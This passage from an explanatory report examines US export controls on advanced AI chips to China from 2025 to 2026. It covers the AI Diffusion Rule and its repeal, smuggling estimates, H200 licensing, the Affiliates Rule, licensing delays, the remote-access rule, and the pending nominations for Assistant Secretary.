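This is a better test for a foundry because it depends on facts the foundry or packager can check. It also favours established companies. A new designer in Taiwan or an allied country can get authorised status by supplying information about itself. Since 13 April 2026, however, it must also have applied for the approved list, and its authorised status ends 180 days after the application.

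### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days the Biden administration tried to control where advanced computing would grow throughout the world. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS released on 13 January 2025, required a licence to send 3A090.a chips to any country and then made exceptions according to three groups of countries:

- **Close partners.** Companies based in 18 places, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive chips without individual licences.
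- **Most other countries.** BIS would usually approve licences until a country had received 790 million TPP in total over 2025 to 2027, and then refuse. This group included India, the United Arab Emirates and some members of the European Union, such as Poland.
- **Embargoed countries.** BIS would continue to refuse most applications for China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, as well as Macau.

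Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the cap came to roughly 50,000 H100s per country. A single buyer's orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards the cap. Data-centre operators could exceed the cap if they passed a security review.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. BIS required a licence to export unpublished weights if training the model had taken 10^26 operations or more. Close partners again had an exception, and published weights remained uncontrolled.

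Running at 40% of their top speed, the 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap would reach the limit of 10^26 operations in about two months. The cap would therefore have let a middle-group country train a model as large as the ones whose weights BIS wanted to protect, but would have stopped it from becoming a major centre of AI computing without American approval. BIS announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

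### Foreign substitutes and the need for allies

Many companies that commented on the 2022 rule supported its aims but thought it would damage American industry for little benefit. They argued that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts to escape US jurisdiction, and that competitors abroad would take the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it would consider how easily a buyer could replace an item when making licensing decisions, and that the controls were too urgent to wait for other countries. It described them as "in anticipation of" an international agreement.

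Kevin Wolf, by then back in private practice, explained why such an agreement is difficult. He told Congress, in *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*, that the new controls respond to strategic threats from particular countries, namely China and Russia. The traditional system controls items more directly connected to weapons, whatever the country, and its members agree the lists together. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block a proposal. In a 2022 article with Emily Weinstein, then at Georgetown University, Wolf proposed a new arrangement among close allies for controls of this kind. As Assistant Secretary in 2013, he had warned of the same "design out" problem with minor military parts.

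The objection is stronger for chipmaking equipment than for chips. The foreign direct product rule already covers the Taiwanese factories that make most advanced AI chips, so a Chinese buyer who cannot get one from Nvidia has few good foreign alternatives. But Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the equipment. According to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that allied sales of equivalent tools had improved Chinese chipmaking while taking market share from American firms.

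The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* gives an example. The Dutch company ASML makes immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch government still lets it ship some models to certain Chinese firms for making older types of chip. The firms then stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production lines, and all of Huawei's AI chips depend on such equipment. As the critics had warned, Chinese factories got the capability from an allied supplier despite the American controls. But the remedy is tighter allied controls, which repealing the American ones would not bring about.

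### Smuggling, lost sales and China's computing capacity

In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described persistent attempts to obtain chips through intermediaries and shell companies, and concluded that its controls had been effective but had not entirely prevented diversion. Outside estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That middle figure is nearly three times the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country over three years. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support, so controls can slow a buyer down even if they don't stop all smuggling.

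Lost sales matter for security as well as profit, because American chip companies pay for research out of their revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", but soon afterwards said it was "nanoseconds behind". Some opponents of the controls argue that the United States may as well sell American chips to China, because China is catching up so fast in making its own.

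This argument depends on how well China can replace the chips. If Chinese factories could supply enough good ones, the controls would reduce Nvidia's sales and achieve little. If they can't, every chip Nvidia sells there adds to China's capacity.

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to a shortage of advanced AI chips in China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argued in testimony that the American lead in AI computing was large and growing, and that the conduct of China's leaders showed they knew it (FDD, 2026). David Feith, a former National Security Council official, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called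 limited access to advanced chips a major constraint (Feith, 2026).

Kessler was responsible for the controls, and both think-tank witnesses wanted to keep them strong. The companies' complaints are more persuasive, since executives have little to gain from telling investors that they are short of chips. These complaints suggest that the controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. They are much weaker evidence of whether the rules have achieved BIS's stated aim of holding back China's military, which may need only a small share of the country's chips and could have first claim on them.

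## AI chip controls without a confirmed Assistant Secretary since 2025

President Trump chose a replacement for Kendler within a month of taking office, but the full Senate never voted on the nomination. Since then, BIS has made it possible for China to buy more powerful AI chips, suspended one of its rules, and issued another that BIS says other parts of the government wrote.

### Landon Heid's nomination

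Landon Heid spent five years as a diplomat, partly at the US embassy in Beijing, before joining the staff of the House Select Committee on China, according to the *Prepared Statement of Landon J. Heid* (2025). He helped set the committee's technology policy. In January 2025, a month before his nomination, the committee endorsed strong global licensing for AI, Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters.

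Heid's most concrete proposal at his hearing on 10 April was to copy the Treasury's sanctions rule and extend the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed parties. At the time, a listing did not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries, so a listed Chinese company could buy American goods through an unlisted subsidiary in Malaysia. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List* quotes him calling the change "a simple fix you could do relatively quickly".

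In written answers to the Senate Banking Committee, published in *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid* (2025), Heid said that when deciding whether to use controls, he would consider whether China could buy an equivalent product elsewhere or make its own. He said the United States might not be justified in acting alone if a foreign product was better than the American one and a control would bring negligible benefit. If an export posed a serious threat, he said, the United States should act first and then press its allies to match the control, possibly by using tariffs. This reasoning favours controls on AI chips, because Chinese buyers have few good substitutes.

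Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Heid to commit to updating the chip controls at least once a year. He agreed only that BIS should update them "frequently". He promised to work against China's remote use of advanced AI technology and answered "No" when asked if he would relax controls on a strategic technology at Xi Jinping's request.

The committee approved Heid on 6 May in a 13–11 party-line vote. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls*, Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised him for refusing to rule out lifting controls on Russia. The nomination had still not received a floor vote when Trump withdrew it on 1 October, almost five months later.

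Neither Heid nor the White House said why Trump withdrew the nomination. Freifeld reported that Heid was by then working at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. Trump may have wanted to keep him there. Chris McGuire, who had left the State Department that summer, called the withdrawal "very concerning" and feared it meant weaker limits on technology sales to China. BIS did relax its policy on some chips three and a half months later, but that doesn't show Trump's reason for the withdrawal.

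The main rules of the following months do not name an acting Assistant Secretary. Julia A. Khersonsky signed two of them as Deputy Assistant Secretary for Strategic Trade, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler signed a third. The signatures don't show who has been chairing ACEP. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS whether the committee was still meeting regularly.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the H200

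In May 2025 BIS told companies that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and promised to replace it with a different system. Industry and foreign governments had protested against the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts had also objected at Heid's hearing. He shared the rule's aims but thought that its limits on about 150 countries, including Israel, would push them towards cheap Chinese technology.

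The rule stayed in the EAR for another 18 months. Companies could not be sure which parts still mattered, because some parts restated older BIS guidance.

In July 2025, the administration also reversed its April restriction on sales to China of Nvidia's H20, the chip with a TPP just below the 3A090 threshold.

The H200 was a much bigger concession. It has about the same computing power as the H100, so its TPP is close to 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule, kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of refusal for China and Macau with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which 3A090.a applies to any chip.

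To qualify, an exporter must show that:

- the sale will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them
- the total computing power of that product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received
- the buyer screens its own customers, and no military users will get access, even remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the United States.

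The exporter must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The second condition can allow large exports, because the limit rises with American sales. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could seek licences to send up to 500,000 to China. That is ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country in its middle group over three years.

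The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS may therefore approve a Chinese company's application for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but it will presume denial if the same company wants them for its data centre in Malaysia. In the same week, Trump signed a proclamation putting a 25% duty on chips such as the H200 that are made abroad and pass through the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Chips for China must pass through the United States to qualify, because the laboratory has to test them there.

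Kessler defended the policy in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The sales also give Chinese developers computing power they have had trouble getting elsewhere. The trade seems to have started slowly. *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Kessler spoke of "very few" H200s before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026.

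### The Affiliates Rule and talks with China

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025, the day before Trump withdrew Heid's nomination. The rule resembles the ownership proposal Heid had described to senators, but that isn't evidence that he wrote it. It extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, directly or through other companies. Listed companies' shares are added together, so if one owns 30% of a distributor and another owns 20%, the restrictions apply to the distributor. An exporter therefore has to investigate who owns its customer as well as check the customer's name against the list.

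The rule lasted less than six weeks. The White House announced a suspension on 1 November, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it into effect on 10 November. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which Khersonsky signed, set the restrictions to return automatically a year later. BIS estimated that the suspension would save companies 245 licence applications over the year. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, because many exporters would give up a sale rather than apply for a licence that BIS usually refuses.

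Kessler signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which postponed the return of the restrictions by two months, to 10 January 2027, and gave no reason. On the day BIS published it, China extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations, also by two months. China's commerce ministry linked its decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching dates suggest that the American extension was part of the same bargain. More broadly, the law firm Miller & Chevalier sees the American government as having increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool rather than mainly for national security.

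### Licensing delays and the Entity List

Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS had also slowed its ordinary work almost to a halt. Her letter to Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 29 July 2026, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), compares recent figures with earlier ones:

| | Recent | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time | 62 days in 2025 | 38 days in 2023 |
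| Applications processed | 30,500 in 2025 | About 38,000 a year in 2019–2023, from the letter's figure of a 20% fall |
| Additions to the Entity List | None since 9 October 2025 | 465 entries in 2023 |

The letter takes the 30,500 from BIS's annual report for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024 and so includes the last months of the Biden administration. The 62 days has weaker support, since the letter cites only a Politico article for it. The letter is also inconsistent about the Entity List. It reports no additions since October 2025, but later gives the number for 2026 as four. The four are probably BIS notices in the *Federal Register*, which the letter counts elsewhere.

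An average of 62 days is within the 90-day limit on licence reviews, but some applications could have taken much longer. The letter cites reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. It suggests this was because the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff and Kessler was reportedly reviewing large amounts of paperwork himself. The vacancy may have added to the delay but probably did not cause most of it, since career officials handle nearly all applications without the Assistant Secretary.

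The letter also cites reports that more than 100 companies were left off the Entity List after officials flagged them as security risks. One passage says BIS refused to add them, but another says the Trump administration blocked BIS from adding them, which would mean the White House made the decision rather than the bureau.

Senator Elizabeth Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and the letter omits evidence in BIS's favour. Miller & Chevalier's review of 2025 and early 2026 describes a renewed focus on enforcement. Still, a list that BIS does not update becomes less useful each month because companies can replace listed subsidiaries with new ones, which the suspension of the Affiliates Rule made easier.

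### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Controls on shipments don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. If a Malaysian company buys Nvidia servers and rents them to a Chinese AI developer over the internet, the developer gets the computing power without owning or importing a chip. The 2023 rule required a licence if the data centre's owner had its headquarters in China, but not simply because a customer did.

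The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, covers such customers. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total of 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones.

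That is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several unlinked data centres. This would not help much with training a large model, which depends on fast links between chips, but it could work for running finished models, where each data centre can serve different users.

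The Malaysian company also needs a licence itself if it takes on Chinese customers after the sale and passes the threshold. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face possible export restrictions. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show users of a shop or social network. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote access arrangements are "contestable".

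BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw an unacceptable risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Commerce also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. A further change gives chip designers in countries subject to a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome the presumption foundries must apply to their chips.

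The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as well as an exception for chip manufacturing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts its own rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the term US government documents have used for AI since Executive Order 14434.) BIS did not explain why it mentioned this. The statement is stronger evidence of who wrote the rule than any signature, and it places the main drafting outside the Commerce Department. Heid had promised senators to work on remote access and later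 joined the National Security Council, but there is no public evidence that he helped write the rule.

The timing was also political. Wang (2026) noted in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the move to close the loophole came shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi. Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Morrison Foerster noted that the risk of advanced chips reaching China was drawing worldwide attention at the time.

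Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's advisers, said on television on 29 November that the government would tighten controls if it found that chips had reached China, and that sales of the next generation of chips would face stricter procedures (Bloomberg, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026).

### Abby Warren's nomination

Trump's second nominee, Abby Warren, was the Commerce Department's Deputy General Counsel for AI and Technology and had also worked in the Senate and the federal courts. Senator Ted Cruz introduced her to the Banking Committee on 23 July 2026 and presented her as someone who would help the United States compete with China, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

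Her testimony, *Opening Statement of Abby Warren* (2026), was more general than Heid's. Heid's opening statement had named China and Huawei as targets, while hers referred only to "adversaries" and "strategic competitors". She thanked Lutnick and Kessler for their support and promised to make controls "effective and enforceable" and to work with Congress, allies and industry. She did not mention the H200, the Affiliates Rule or the licensing delays, and the statement gives little idea of which controls she would tighten or relax. Her work at Commerce had given her experience of negotiating with other departments, which is much of the Assistant Secretary's job.

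There is no public sign of a Senate vote on Abby Warren since the hearing, and the nomination still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.
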